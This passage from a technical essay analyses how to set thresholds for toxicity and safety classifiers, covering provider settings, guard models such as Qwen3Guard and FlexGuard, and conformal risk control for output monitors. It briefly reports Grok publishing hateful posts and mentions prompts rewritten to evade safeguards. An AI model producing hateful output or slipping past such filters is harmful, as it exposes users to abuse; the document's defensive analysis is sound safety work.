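xAI's later documents do not settle the question. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that the company's newest model had come out that month with no system card. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed in August and named malicious use and loss of control as the two main categories of risk. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes filters on users' requests and gives biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material as examples. Since these are only examples, xAI may also have had a filter for hate speech.

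It is therefore unclear whether any classifier scored the July posts before they appeared, or whether a lower threshold would have stopped them. A filter based on a comment classifier might have caught the crudest posts and missed others. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Perspective detected antisemitism only at a very basic level.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (December 2025) describes monitoring Grok's public conversations on X and responding quickly to risks that appear there. This can shorten an incident, but other people may have read a hateful post by the time xAI sees it.

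## Can one classifier serve strict and lenient policies?

Two operators can run the same guard model and need it to block different things. A homework helper for children may have to block every insult, while a writing tool for novelists may have to block only serious threats. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sexual content, which X allows if it is consensual and properly labelled but some Reddit communities restrict. What the score measures determines whether an operator can switch policies by moving a threshold.

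### Three kinds of score

A binary guard model learns from texts labelled safe or unsafe under one policy, and the operator sets a threshold on the predicted probability of "unsafe". *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes a platform built on this idea. Its customers can choose the harm categories and the threshold for each request, with example thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

Other models grade texts by severity. *BingoGuard* (2025) has five levels, from 0 to 4, and an operator can choose the level at which blocking starts. Ding and colleagues' FlexGuard gives a continuous score from 0 to 100, so the operator can set the cut-off anywhere in that range.

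Ranking texts by their probability of being toxic can give a different order from ranking them by severity, as when one text is certainly mild and another is possibly severe. Suppose a strict policy forbids everything from mild insults upwards, and a lenient one forbids only credible threats. One text is certainly a mild insult. Another has a 60% chance of being a credible threat and a 40% chance of being a harmless joke.

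| | Chance of breaking the strict policy | Chance of breaking the lenient policy |
|---|---|---|
| Certain mild insult | 100% | 0% |
| Possible threat | 60% | 60% |

A well-calibrated binary model trained on the strict policy would score the insult 1.0 and the possible threat 0.6. Raising its threshold to 0.7 allows the possible threat and still blocks the insult, which is the opposite of what the lenient policy requires. No threshold on this score can block the threat and allow the insult, because the two policies rank the texts in opposite orders.

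A severity score works better for this pair, but it also reduces each text to one number. Suppose a mild insult scores 30, a credible threat 90 and a joke 0. The possible threat might then score 54, the probability-weighted average of 90 and 0. A cut-off of 50 blocks the possible threat and allows the insult. A cut-off of 60 allows both, even though the possible threat is more likely than not to be real. A model that gave a probability for each severity level would avoid this problem, because the operator could add up the probabilities of the forbidden levels and apply the cost rule to the total.

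A probability threshold is also useful only if the scores are spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its probabilities were at 0 or 1. Moving such a model's threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 changes almost nothing. With its false positive rate capped at 1%, the model kept about a tenth of its recall. The paper's own guard model, which gives a verdict without reasoning, had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, so its threshold remained useful.

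The reasoning itself seems to cause the extreme scores. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) stopped models after each token of their reasoning and measured the probability of "unsafe" at that point. On average, this probability rose steadily to near certainty, even for safe texts.

### What the main providers let customers adjust

According to Google's *Safety settings*, a guide to the Gemini API, customers can set separate blocking thresholds for harassment, hate speech and other categories. They can block text with a high probability of being unsafe, at least a medium probability, or at least a low one. These settings don't account for severity. In the guide's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although a reader may find the second more severe. These filters have been off by default since Gemini 2.5, but protections against content that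 endangers children are always on.

Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes a different arrangement for the same family of models, in which the filter gives each answer a probability score and a severity score in every category. By default, the API blocks an answer if either score reaches the chosen level, while the web console uses only the probability. In one sample result, hate speech is rated "negligible" for probability and "low" for severity. If a customer chose to block hate speech rated "low" or higher, the API would block that answer but the console would let it through.

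The API's default rule works poorly for a lenient policy. A text that is certainly a mild insult has a high probability of being harassment, so every setting except off blocks it. To allow mild insults but block severe ones, a customer would have to write their own rule using both scores. Google Cloud has an option that returns the scores without blocking anything, but does not offer it to every customer.

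Microsoft's settings filter text by severity, which Microsoft defines by the consequences of showing the text. Its text classifier rates severity from 0 to 7, and customers of its Foundry service see four levels: safe, low, medium and high. In Microsoft's examples for hate, "I hate you! You are so stupid." is low, a claim that old people should not be hired is medium, and a call to wipe out an identity group is high. The default for text models blocks medium and high, so it allows the insult and blocks the other two examples.

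Customers can move the cut-off between these levels, but Microsoft decides what belongs in each. The low level for hate includes text that protects identity groups and slurs quoted in research papers. The medium level for violence includes historical references to the Holocaust that do not endorse it. The default setting may therefore block part of a history lesson, although Microsoft also lists history among the acceptable contexts for the safe level.

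The names of the settings can also be misleading. Microsoft describes the "low" threshold as the least restrictive and "high" as the most restrictive, but "low" flags everything from low severity upwards and "high" flags only the most severe texts. An administrator who trusted these descriptions would loosen the filter while trying to tighten it. Wang and Li call a threshold of 0.3 "low" and 0.7 "high". The 0.3 threshold flags more text, so "low" must refer to the threshold and not to the filter's sensitivity.

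OpenAI's moderation service returns a yes-or-no flag and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each category. The company's guide describes no sensitivity setting, so developers who want a stricter or more lenient filter have to choose their own cut-offs. Wang and Li count this as a drawback, though comparing a score with a cut-off takes only a line of code. Developers can also use the categories to filter roughly by severity. For example, OpenAI scores harassment separately from harassment that includes threats of violence, so a lenient operator can act only on the second score.

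Amazon's filter acts on confidence as well, according to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its moderation model. Google Cloud does not update the adjustable filter of a model version it has already released, so the meaning of a Google Cloud setting can change only when a customer moves to a newer model.

### Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes

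The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) introduces guard models with a third label, "controversial", for texts whose harmfulness depends on context or application. An operator treats these texts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

The Qwen team created the "controversial" label from disagreements between models. They noticed that a guard model becomes more permissive when its training data contains more safe examples. They therefore split their data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the half it had not seen, and the team marked the texts on which the pair disagreed as controversial. Finally, they used a larger model to clean up the labels.

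A text can be in this group because it is mildly harmful or because its meaning is unclear. Wang and Li object that an operator has to accept or reject the whole group. Ding and colleagues tuned a threshold on Qwen3Guard by reading the probabilities of the words "safe" and "unsafe" in its answer, so Wang and Li go too far when they argue that nobody can do this because the model answers in formatted text.

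Which mode works better depends on the policy behind the test labels. Ding and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter version on users' prompts from several benchmarks, with these F1 scores:

| Benchmark | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 63.84 | 81.26 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.54 | 80.97 |
| WildGuard | 89.11 | 86.43 |
| Aegis2.0 | 86.23 | 82.39 |

The Qwen team's own results show the same pattern, with 68.9 and 82.8 on ToxicChat and 86.1 and 82.5 on Aegis2.0. The third label accounted for much of the difference on ToxicChat, where a 4-billion-parameter version trained without it had an F1 of 71.1, compared with 80.9 for the loose mode of a version trained with it.

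The Qwen team reports that Qwen3Guard averages an F1 of 90.0 over seven benchmarks of English prompts, using the better of its strict and loose modes for each benchmark. Using one mode throughout, it averages 86.2 in strict mode and 86.3 in loose mode, both slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, an earlier guard model in the same comparison. Qwen3Guard's lead on these prompts therefore depends on choosing the mode after seeing the test labels. A deployer would have to label a sample of their own traffic to find the better mode.

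The choice matters less for a filter on a model's answers. There the reported average is 83.9, and using strict mode throughout gives 83.6.

### How FlexGuard learns a severity score

Ding and colleagues define five severity tiers and three policies. Each tier covers 20 points of FlexGuard's scale, so the policies correspond to cut-offs at 20, 40 and 60.

| Tier | Score | Strict (20) | Moderate (40) | Loose (60) |
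|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0–20 | allow | allow | allow |
| Low | 20–40 | block | allow | allow |
| Moderate | 40–60 | block | block | allow |
| High | 60–80 | block | block | block |
| Extreme | 80–100 | block | block | block |

The tiers follow a written rubric for each kind of harm. The rubric for discrimination and harassment in users' prompts puts slurs in the middle tier, systematic hate speech in the fourth, and incitement to violence in the fifth.

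Most public training data only says whether a text is safe or unsafe. To get severity scores, the researchers gave the rubric to Doubao-1.6-Pro, a language model from ByteDance, and had it score each training text. They then used the original label to correct the score r′:

- for a text labelled safe, r = 0.4 × r′
- for a text labelled unsafe, r = 40 + 0.6 × r′

If Doubao gives a text a score of 70, the corrected score is 28 if the dataset labels the text safe and 82 if it labels it unsafe. The correction keeps safe texts at or below 40 and unsafe texts at or above 40. It also changes scores that needed no correction. For example, an unsafe text with a score of 50, in the middle of the moderate tier, moves to 70, in the middle of the high tier. Even so, agreement with human annotators rose slightly, from 69.9% to 72.1% on prompts and from 63.2% to 65.1% on answers.

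FlexGuard starts from Qwen3-8B, a general language model. It first learns to imitate examples that contain step-by-step reasoning, a category of harm and a score. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for being close to the target score r. If it predicts r̂, the reward for the score is

2 − 4 × |r̂ − r| / max(r, 100 − r).

With a target of 80, a prediction of 80 earns 2 points, 60 earns 1, and 0 earns −2. The model gains another point for the right category and loses one for a wrong one. A near miss is penalized much less than a large error, whereas a reward based only on "safe" and "unsafe" would be the same for all errors on the same side of the line.

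FlexGuard writes its score as a number, so the score does not depend on the probability of a verdict, which reasoning tends to push to 0 or 1. But writing out the reasoning takes time. The reasoning model tested in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* took about 10 seconds per verdict, compared with 0.07 seconds for the model without reasoning. FlexGuard's scores can also vary between runs because the researchers sampled its output randomly, so a text near a cut-off might pass once and fail the next time.

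### Results under three policies

To compare guard models, Ding and colleagues built FlexBench from existing public benchmarks. It contains 2,000 prompts and 2,000 answers, each answer with its prompt. Only 282 of the prompts and 211 of the answers involve hate, harassment or discrimination, so the results mostly concern other harms, such as violence and illegal activity.

An operator can use FlexGuard with the rubric's thresholds or tune a threshold for each policy. To tune it, the researchers tried values from 0 to 100 on a separate validation set and kept the one with the highest F1. They tuned the other guard models the same way and gave GPT-5 each policy as written instructions. The table shows the F1 scores, and its last row is the score of a filter that flags every text.

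| | Prompts: strict | Prompts: moderate | Prompts: loose | Answers: strict | Answers: moderate | Answers: loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, rubric cut-offs | 80.63 | 83.60 | 76.63 | 75.81 | 83.22 | 77.03 |
| FlexGuard, tuned | 83.99 | 83.08 | 78.26 | 75.81 | 82.68 | 82.38 |
| Qwen3Guard, tuned | 83.01 | 75.23 | 67.06 | 69.16 | 81.16 | 79.52 |
| BingoGuard, tuned | 81.83 | 72.53 | 68.31 | 74.80 | 78.35 | 76.61 |
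| WildGuard, tuned | 78.76 | 74.41 | 59.20 | 66.67 | 54.55 | 74.61 |
| Llama Guard 3, tuned | 66.67 | 54.00 | 56.63 | 66.67 | 70.48 | 69.65 |
| GPT-5, instructed | 70.95 | 77.56 | 71.29 | 74.07 | 81.32 | 76.90 |
| Flagging everything | 66.67 | 54.55 | 40.00 | 66.67 | 54.55 | 40.00 |

On prompts, FlexGuard averages 80.29 with the rubric's cut-offs and 81.78 with tuned ones. Qwen3Guard's score still falls from 83.01 under the strict policy to 67.06 under the loose one, a relative drop of 19.2%, even when its threshold is tuned separately for each policy.

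Tuning FlexGuard's cut-off helped most on answers under the loose policy, where F1 rose from 77.03 to 82.38. The correction to the training scores may explain this gain, since it raised the scores of unsafe texts and a cut-off of 60 may then have caught too many moderate ones. Under the moderate policy, tuning slightly lowered F1 on both prompts and answers. An operator with no labelled data would lose little on average by using the rubric's cut-offs.

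FlexGuard's lead is smaller than the paper suggests. The paper reports a 9.64% advantage over GPT-5 on answers, but the averages, 80.29 and 77.43, give 3.7%. Tuning also lowered some competitors' scores. In loose mode, Qwen3Guard averages 77.83 on answers at its default setting, 2.5 points behind FlexGuard, but only 76.61 after tuning.

On ordinary benchmarks with a single policy, FlexGuard and Qwen3Guard's loose mode score about the same. The paper reports an average of 88.32 for FlexGuard on answers, but the six individual scores average 87.62, compared with 87.59 for Qwen3Guard's loose mode.

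FlexBench can also be used to test Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label. The label works as intended on prompts, where strict mode has an F1 of 82.55 under the strict policy and loose mode only 58.02. On answers, loose mode does better under all three policies, including the strict one (70.59 against 68.97). Strict mode also flags the controversial answers, and this lowers F1 only if the share of unsafe answers among them is less than half of loose mode's F1. So at most about 35% of the controversial answers were even mildly harmful by FlexBench's labels, and most of the additional answers that strict mode would block in an output filter would be acceptable.

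### Where the improvement comes from

Ding and colleagues trained several simpler versions of FlexGuard to see which parts mattered. These are their average F1 scores over the three policies:

| Training | Prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and unsafe labels only | 64.31 | 64.60 |
| Random scores, low for safe and high for unsafe texts | 64.55 | 58.52 |
| Doubao's corrected scores | 77.85 | 77.67 |
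| Reinforcement learning for the category only | 69.69 | 65.75 |
| Full FlexGuard | 81.78 | 80.29 |

The version trained on random scores produces a number from 0 to 100, as FlexGuard does, but its training scores carry no information about severity beyond the original label. It did no better than the binary version on prompts and worse on answers. Most of FlexGuard's gain therefore comes from training data that distinguishes mild harm from severe harm, not from the continuous scale alone.

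The paper also tests Doubao's scores without the correction. For prompts, it reports an average of 66.96 and a lowest score of 73.14. An average cannot be below the lowest value, so at least one of these figures is wrong. For answers, the uncorrected scores average 75.28, which suggests that the correction adds only a couple of points.

The 17-point gap between the binary version and the full model overstates what an operator would gain by switching, because the binary version is much weaker than Qwen3Guard, which averages 75.10 on the same prompts.

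The scores also depend on one language model's judgment. Doubao's labels differed from those of human annotators on about three prompts in ten before the correction, and GPT-5's labels, when the researchers tried it as the judge, differed on almost half. Doubao was more reliable at ordering texts by severity than at placing them in tiers. Its rank correlation with human severity ratings was 0.83 on prompts and 0.81 on answers. That is good enough to train a useful score, but the score can easily put a text near a cut-off on the wrong side.

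FlexBench's labels also began as a language model's drafts. Human annotators checked and corrected the drafts, which raised their speed from about 25 texts an hour to 90. The drafts reportedly matched the annotators' labels at the same rates as Doubao, 69.9% and 63.2%, so Doubao probably wrote them. If annotators left doubtful drafts unchanged, FlexBench favours a model trained on Doubao's scores. FlexGuard also learned from the annotators' rubric, unlike the competing guard models. All the benchmark's texts are in English.

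### What flagging everything would score

Half of FlexBench's texts are benign, and the other four tiers are equally large. The share of unsafe texts, π, is therefore 50% under the strict policy, 37.5% under the moderate one and 25% under the loose one. A filter that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so its F1 is

2π / (1 + π),

or 66.67, 54.55 and 40.00.

Some of the tuned guard models have exactly the scores they would get by flagging everything. Under the strict policy, Llama Guard 3 has a tuned F1 of 66.67 on both prompts and answers, compared with 48.28 and 59.35 at its default setting. Flagging everything would improve on the default F1 scores but make the filter useless. Choosing thresholds by F1 can lead to this outcome whenever a classifier is weak and unsafe texts are common.

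WildGuard's F1 of 54.55 on answers under the moderate policy is probably the result of a tuning error. Its default setting reaches 77.54 there, so a threshold chosen to maximise F1 should have done about as well. The probable error makes WildGuard's average of 65.28 on answers an unfair basis for comparison.

A model can match the score for flagging everything without doing so. WildGuard also scores 66.67 on answers under the strict policy at its default setting, but it cannot have flagged every text, because the same verdicts score 77.54 under the moderate policy.

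The changing share of unsafe texts also affects the F1 of models that do not flag everything. If a classifier had a recall of 83% and a false positive rate of 17% under every policy, its F1 would be 83.0 under the strict policy, 78.5 under the moderate one and 70.9 under the loose one, a fall of 12 points. With a recall of 78% and a false positive rate of 10%, F1 would fall by 8 points, from 83 to 75. Half or more of Qwen3Guard's 16-point fall on prompts could therefore come from the changing share of unsafe texts rather than from difficulty in following a lenient policy. FlexGuard's F1 fell by only about 6 points under the same change, so its better performance under the loose policy is probably real.

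Under the strict policy, so many answers count as harmful that flagging all of them would give an F1 of about 67. Qwen3Guard scores 69.16, only 2.5 points higher, and FlexGuard scores 75.81, 9 points higher. Under the loose policy, both models beat flagging everything by about 40 points. These guard models can find severely harmful answers fairly well, but they have much more trouble telling mildly harmful answers from benign ones. A strict output filter must make that distinction, and moving the cut-off cannot improve a model's ability to make it.

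### Giving the guard model the policy as text

Policies differ in more than severity. An operator might want to allow explicit sexual content but block every insult, and no single cut-off can express that policy. Separate thresholds for each category can, but they can't express a rule that allows insults between fictional characters and forbids them when the chatbot addresses the user.

A guard model that reads the policy along with the text could in principle apply such a rule. On FlexBench, Doubao-1.8 did this with an average F1 of 77.26 on prompts, ahead of every tuned guard model except FlexGuard, and it needed no validation data. GPT-5 averaged 73.26. Although both models were given each policy, their scores varied more across policies than one would hope, with Doubao-1.8 ranging from 73.80 to 79.90.

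*SingGuard* (2026) trains a guard model for this task, changing the rules during training so that the model cannot rely on one fixed list of harms. In tests where the policy changed, its accuracy was 74%, compared with 65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model. One remaining difficulty is over-blocking, because the model has to identify a text as harmful in the ordinary sense and still let it through when the current policy allows it.

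## Can a threshold be chosen with a statistical guarantee?

A threshold chosen by weighing costs or maximising F1 can still let through more toxic text than the operator expected. Conformal risk control uses labelled examples to find a threshold that keeps one kind of error within a chosen limit on average. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves that this works for any classifier, however poor its scores, if the labelled examples resemble future texts.

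### From labelled outputs to a threshold

The operator has people label n randomly chosen outputs as toxic or acceptable. Each output i then gets a loss L_i(τ), which is 1 if the output is toxic and a filter with threshold τ would let it through, and 0 otherwise. The operator sets a limit α and chooses the most permissive threshold for which

(Σ L_i(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The chance that the next output is toxic and gets through is then at most α. If no threshold meets the condition, the filter has to block everything.

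Suppose α is 1%. With 99 toxic examples, the left side is 1/100 even with no misses, so the threshold must catch every example. With fewer than 99, no threshold meets the condition. With 999, the condition allows nine misses, since (9 + 1)/1,000 is exactly 1%. The operator can sort the toxic examples by score and set the threshold at the tenth-lowest, so that nine pass.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next output as a miss, because nobody has labelled it yet. If its label were known, the operator could choose the most permissive threshold with an average loss of at most α over all n + 1 outputs. The next output is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that threshold would be at most α. The operator's actual threshold is at least as strict, because it is calculated as if the next output were a miss. A stricter threshold never lets through a text that a more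 lenient one would block, so the expected loss is still at most α.

This last step can fail for a filter that regenerates flagged answers, as Welbl and colleagues' filter did. A lower threshold might reject an acceptable answer and replace it with a toxic one that scores lower. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if lowering the threshold can increase the loss, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. They fix this by counting a miss if the text would be a miss at the chosen threshold or at any stricter one, which can make the filter much stricter than necessary. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof really depends on stability, roughly meaning that one more example would hardly change the result.

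### Toxic passes and the miss rate

A limit on the share of outputs that are toxic and pass the filter is useful only if it is below the base rate, which is 0.5% in the million-output example. At threshold B, toxic outputs that pass the filter make up 0.1% of all outputs, and a guarantee at that level requires at least 999 examples. At threshold A, the share is 0.025%, and a guarantee requires at least 3,999 examples. About 20 of those 3,999 would be toxic, and the filter would have to catch all of them.

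An operator may care more about the miss rate, the share of toxic outputs that get through. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to the unsafe examples alone. A 1% limit on the miss rate therefore requires at least 99 toxic examples, and at a base rate of 0.5%, people would have to label about 19,800 random outputs to find them. Looking for toxic examples among the high-scoring texts would take less labelling, but the resulting threshold would be too lenient because those are the examples the classifier already detects.

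If toxic texts become twice as common but are otherwise like the old ones, the miss rate stays the same while toxic passes double.

### Average and high-probability guarantees

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the average in conformal risk control is taken over both the labelled examples and the new text. Suppose many operators each label 999 outputs from the same traffic and allow nine misses. If more than 1% of the outputs are toxic, the operators' true rates of toxic passes average 1%, but about 46% of the operators have a rate above 1%. Tong and colleagues found a similar result for thresholds that capped the false positive rate in a sample.

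An operator who wants 95% confidence that their own rate is at most 1% must allow fewer misses. The last column of the table comes from the binomial distribution.

| Labelled outputs | Misses allowed for a 1% limit on average | Misses allowed for a 1% limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | no threshold qualifies |
| 299 | 2 | 0 |
| 999 | 9 | 4 |
| 9,999 | 99 | 83 |

Schirmer and colleagues suggest the high-probability version when a single violation is costly and there are enough labelled examples.

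### Controlling the worst outputs

A count of misses doesn't measure how toxic each one is. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at a level of 0.9 is the average toxicity of the worst 10% of outputs. If nine outputs in ten have a toxicity of 0 and the rest average 0.6, the overall mean is 0.06, but the CVaR is 0.6.

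Choosing a cut-off requires several answers to each of many prompts, with a human rating for every answer. For each prompt and each possible cut-off, the method keeps the answers that a machine scores below the cut-off and records the worst human rating among them. Raising the cut-off only adds answers, so the worst rating can never fall, which avoids the problem with regeneration. The method then estimates the CVaR of these worst ratings, adds a margin for sampling error, and takes the highest cut-off up to which the total stays within the limit.

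Once the cut-off is set, the chatbot generates answers until one scores below it. If half the answers to a prompt pass, this takes two attempts on average, and if 5% pass, it takes 20. A few difficult prompts can account for most of the attempts. If nine prompts in ten need only one attempt and the tenth has a 5% pass rate, the average is 2.9 attempts per prompt.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, with 40 answers per prompt from Llama 2 7B. They chose the cut-off on 60% of the prompts and checked it on the rest. The CVaR stayed within the limits they set, which ranged from 0.15 to 0.35. They also compared three machine scorers, whose rank correlations with the "human" ratings were 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78. The chatbot needed more attempts when the scorer agreed less with these ratings, but a poor scorer does not invalidate the guarantee.

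However, no person rated these answers. Detoxify supplied the "human" ratings, and the machine scorers were versions of Detoxify that the researchers had retrained on biased samples. This test supports the statistics but doesn't show how large the drawbacks would be with real raters, since people may recognise hate that every version of Detoxify misses. Choosing the cut-off with real ratings could also require 192,000 of them, because the researchers used 6,000 prompts for this step and kept up to 32 answers per prompt.

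The guarantee for their main method is also only approximate in a finite sample. Two alternatives have exact guarantees, but they were stricter than necessary and needed more attempts.

### Stopping an answer while the model writes it

Schirmer and colleagues apply risk control to a monitor that checks a text as it appears. After each turn or token, a classifier estimates the probability that the text so far is safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this probability falls below a cut-off. Longer texts have more chances to set off a false alarm, as they do when a filter scores each sentence separately. The researchers therefore judge each conversation or answer as a whole, counting a safe one as a false alarm if it triggers the monitor at any point.

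The monitor was tested on two collections of harmful and harmless exchanges, with limits set on its false alarm rate. FineHarm contains single answers, and its classifier had been trained on the same dataset to judge individual tokens. Anthropic's red-teaming data contains longer conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from a language model, and Llama Guard supplied the probabilities for these. The false alarm rate stayed within the limits on both collections. The monitor caught nearly all the harmful answers in FineHarm but less than 80% of the unsafe red-teaming conversations. A limit on false alarms does not prevent misses, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

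The single cut-off raised alarms earlier than a method that trains a separate model for every step. Schirmer and colleagues also tried limiting the miss rate, but only for detecting wrong answers to mathematics problems. Misses stayed within the limit, but a strict limit led to many false alarms.

### When the examples no longer match the traffic

All these guarantees need labelled examples that represent future texts. Conformal risk control formally requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the labelled examples and the next output must be equally likely. Random draws from unchanging traffic satisfy this condition.

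A new chatbot can break exchangeability because its toxic texts may differ from the old one's. If it avoids slurs but still produces polite insults, its toxic texts may score lower and pass more often. A new user population can change how common toxicity is. If the share of toxic outputs goes from 2% to 6% and the filter still misses half of them, the toxic texts that pass rise from 1% to 3% of all outputs. A new policy changes the labels, so text once labeled acceptable may now count as toxic.

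The fix depends on what changed. If the policy changed, people can relabel the old examples, whose scores are still valid. If the chatbot changed, they usually need to label new outputs. If only the mix of texts changed, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the operator can reweight the examples, so that a kind of text that has become twice as common counts twice as much. Reweighting doesn't help with a new policy, because it assumes that the same text would still get the same label.

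The possible damage from a change in traffic depends on the total variation distance d between the old and new traffic, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. If the labelled examples are independent draws from the old traffic, the expected rate of toxic passes in the new traffic is at most α + d. With a limit α of 1%, a distance of 0.05 allows a rate of up to 6%. The operator can rarely know d without labelling some of the new traffic.

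### Updating the threshold after each text

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the error level after every outcome instead of assuming that the data stay the same. In their tests on share prices, a method without such corrections failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while theirs stayed near its target. Applied directly to a toxicity threshold, the update is

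τ_{t+1} = τ_t + γ(α − m_t),

where m_t is 1 if text t was toxic and got through, and 0 otherwise. The step size γ determines how fast the threshold moves. With α at 1% and γ at 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers the threshold by 0.00495 and any other text raises it by 0.00005. It therefore takes 99 texts without a miss to undo the effect of one miss. A larger γ reacts faster to change but makes the threshold less steady.

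The threshold falls only after the filter lets a toxic text through, and once it reaches zero the filter blocks everything. Over T texts, the rate of toxic passes therefore cannot exceed α by more than (τ_1 + γ)/(γT), whatever the texts are like. For a threshold that starts at 0.5, this margin is about 0.1 percentage points after 100,000 texts. But the bound applies only to the whole period, so a month of overly strict filtering can offset a week in which many toxic texts pass.

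The update requires a label for every miss, but operators of toxicity filters seldom label texts that passed. If the operator counts all unlabelled texts as acceptable, the threshold climbs from 0.5 to 1 over 10,000 texts and the filter stops working. User complaints only partly replace these labels. If users report one miss in ten and enough outputs are toxic, the update will hold the reported misses at 1% while the true rate is closer to 10%.

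### Random audits

Suppose the operator of threshold B in the million-output example has people label a random 1% of the texts that pass, or about 9,900 texts. This sample would contain about ten of the 1,000 misses, and the operator would multiply the number found by 100 to estimate the total. With so few misses in the sample, the estimate would often be wrong by 30% or more.

The operator can also use audits to update the threshold. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) gives a version of the update for labels that arrive with a known probability p. The threshold moves only when there is a label, and the step is γ/p instead of γ. If the operator audits 5% of texts, an audited miss lowers the threshold by 0.099 and any other audited text raises it by 0.001. The average movement is the same as with full labels, but each step is 20 times as large, so a smaller γ may be sensible.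 *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) presents a method that uses prior knowledge and keeps a long-run guarantee with occasional labels.

*Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) offers a stronger guarantee and names toxicity filter thresholds as one use for it. The filter starts at its strictest setting and becomes more lenient as evidence accumulates. With 95% confidence, it never adopts a threshold whose true error rate is above the limit, however often the operator checks the results.

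The method works like a series of bets. Each candidate threshold starts with a stake of 1, which grows when misses are rarer than the limit and shrinks after a miss. If a threshold is unsafe, the bets are unfavourable, and the chance that its stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. So the filter can adopt a threshold once its stake and those of all stricter thresholds have reached 20. If the limit is 1%, the bets are as large as permitted and there are no misses, this takes 299 labels, the same number as in the table. If the operator audits a random 5% of texts, collecting that many labels takes about 6,000 texts.

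Random audits thus save no labels here, but targeted ones can. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro show that the probability of auditing a text should ideally rise with the uncertainty about whether it is a miss. Every text still needs some chance of being audited, or the operator would never discover a polite insult that scores 0.02. In simulations and on an image dataset, targeted audits led to less conservative thresholds than random ones with the same number of labels. The guarantee assumes that the texts are independent draws from unchanging traffic. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) handles changing traffic by sampling only from a recent window and calculating an upper limit on the current error rate.

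*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed for traffic that may change and for settings where nobody labels a text after the system has decided on it. The method sends a random share of texts to people to label instead of deciding on them automatically, about 5% of 8,000 texts or 1% of a million. It uses each label to check how every candidate threshold would have done on that text, and increasingly favours the thresholds that have done well.

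They tested it on users' prompts, with one label for safe prompts and 13 for different risks. The classifier gave each prompt a list of the labels it could not rule out. Without such lists, its accuracy was 79% on ordinary prompts and 59% on prompts rewritten to evade safeguards. With labels for about 5% of the prompts, the method needed slightly longer lists than adaptive conformal inference did with a label for every prompt.

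The proven guarantee is much weaker than this result. With 32 candidate thresholds and the 6,404 rewritten prompts, the guaranteed share of lists that contain the right label is 25 percentage points below the level the operator sets. With a million prompts, it is still 4.7 points below. Either gap is far too wide for a 1% limit on toxic passes. The guarantee also doesn't cover users who adapt their prompts to the filter's earlier decisions.

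### When no threshold can meet the limit

Some limits are out of reach unless the filter blocks a large share of outputs. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, considers a limit α on the share of bad outputs among those that users see. Even a perfect filter, which blocks only bad outputs, must block at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all outputs, where μ is the share that would be bad without a filter. For hostile prompts with a μ of 30%, a 1% limit means blocking at least 29% of answers.

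The minimum is low for ordinary traffic. In the million-output example, a limit of 0.1% requires the filter to block at least 4,004 texts. Threshold B blocks 8,975 and still narrowly exceeds the limit, at 0.101%. The better a filter's scores rank the texts, the closer it can get to the minimum. If the scores carry no information, the filter can guarantee the limit only by blocking everything.

Kotte tested such guarantees on tasks like extracting names and answering questions, where errors are far more common than toxicity is in ordinary chatbot traffic. The best method could certify 80 of the 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit, and none of the 80 exceeded its limit in the main test. When Kotte applied thresholds to a different dataset from the one used to choose them, 14 of 16 cases exceeded the limit.

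An adaptive update also exceeded the limit in 14 of the 16 cases, but this is weak evidence against such updates. Kotte's update targets the share of bad outputs among all inputs, while the limit applies to the share among only the outputs shown. The printed formula also lowers the threshold after errors, which in Kotte's setting lets more outputs through. If the experiments used that formula, the update moved the threshold in the wrong direction.

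Kotte also proves that if the data can change arbitrarily, no method that relies only on feedback about displayed outputs can guarantee, at every moment and with a chosen level of confidence, that the error rate stays within the limit, unless it never shows an output. Many toxicity filters get even less feedback, because nobody labels most of the texts that pass. A monitor that received labels for every output, including the withheld ones, stayed within the limit in all 16 cases. On data where the limit was achievable, it still showed 65–97% of outputs.

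## Should the threshold differ between languages, groups and uses?

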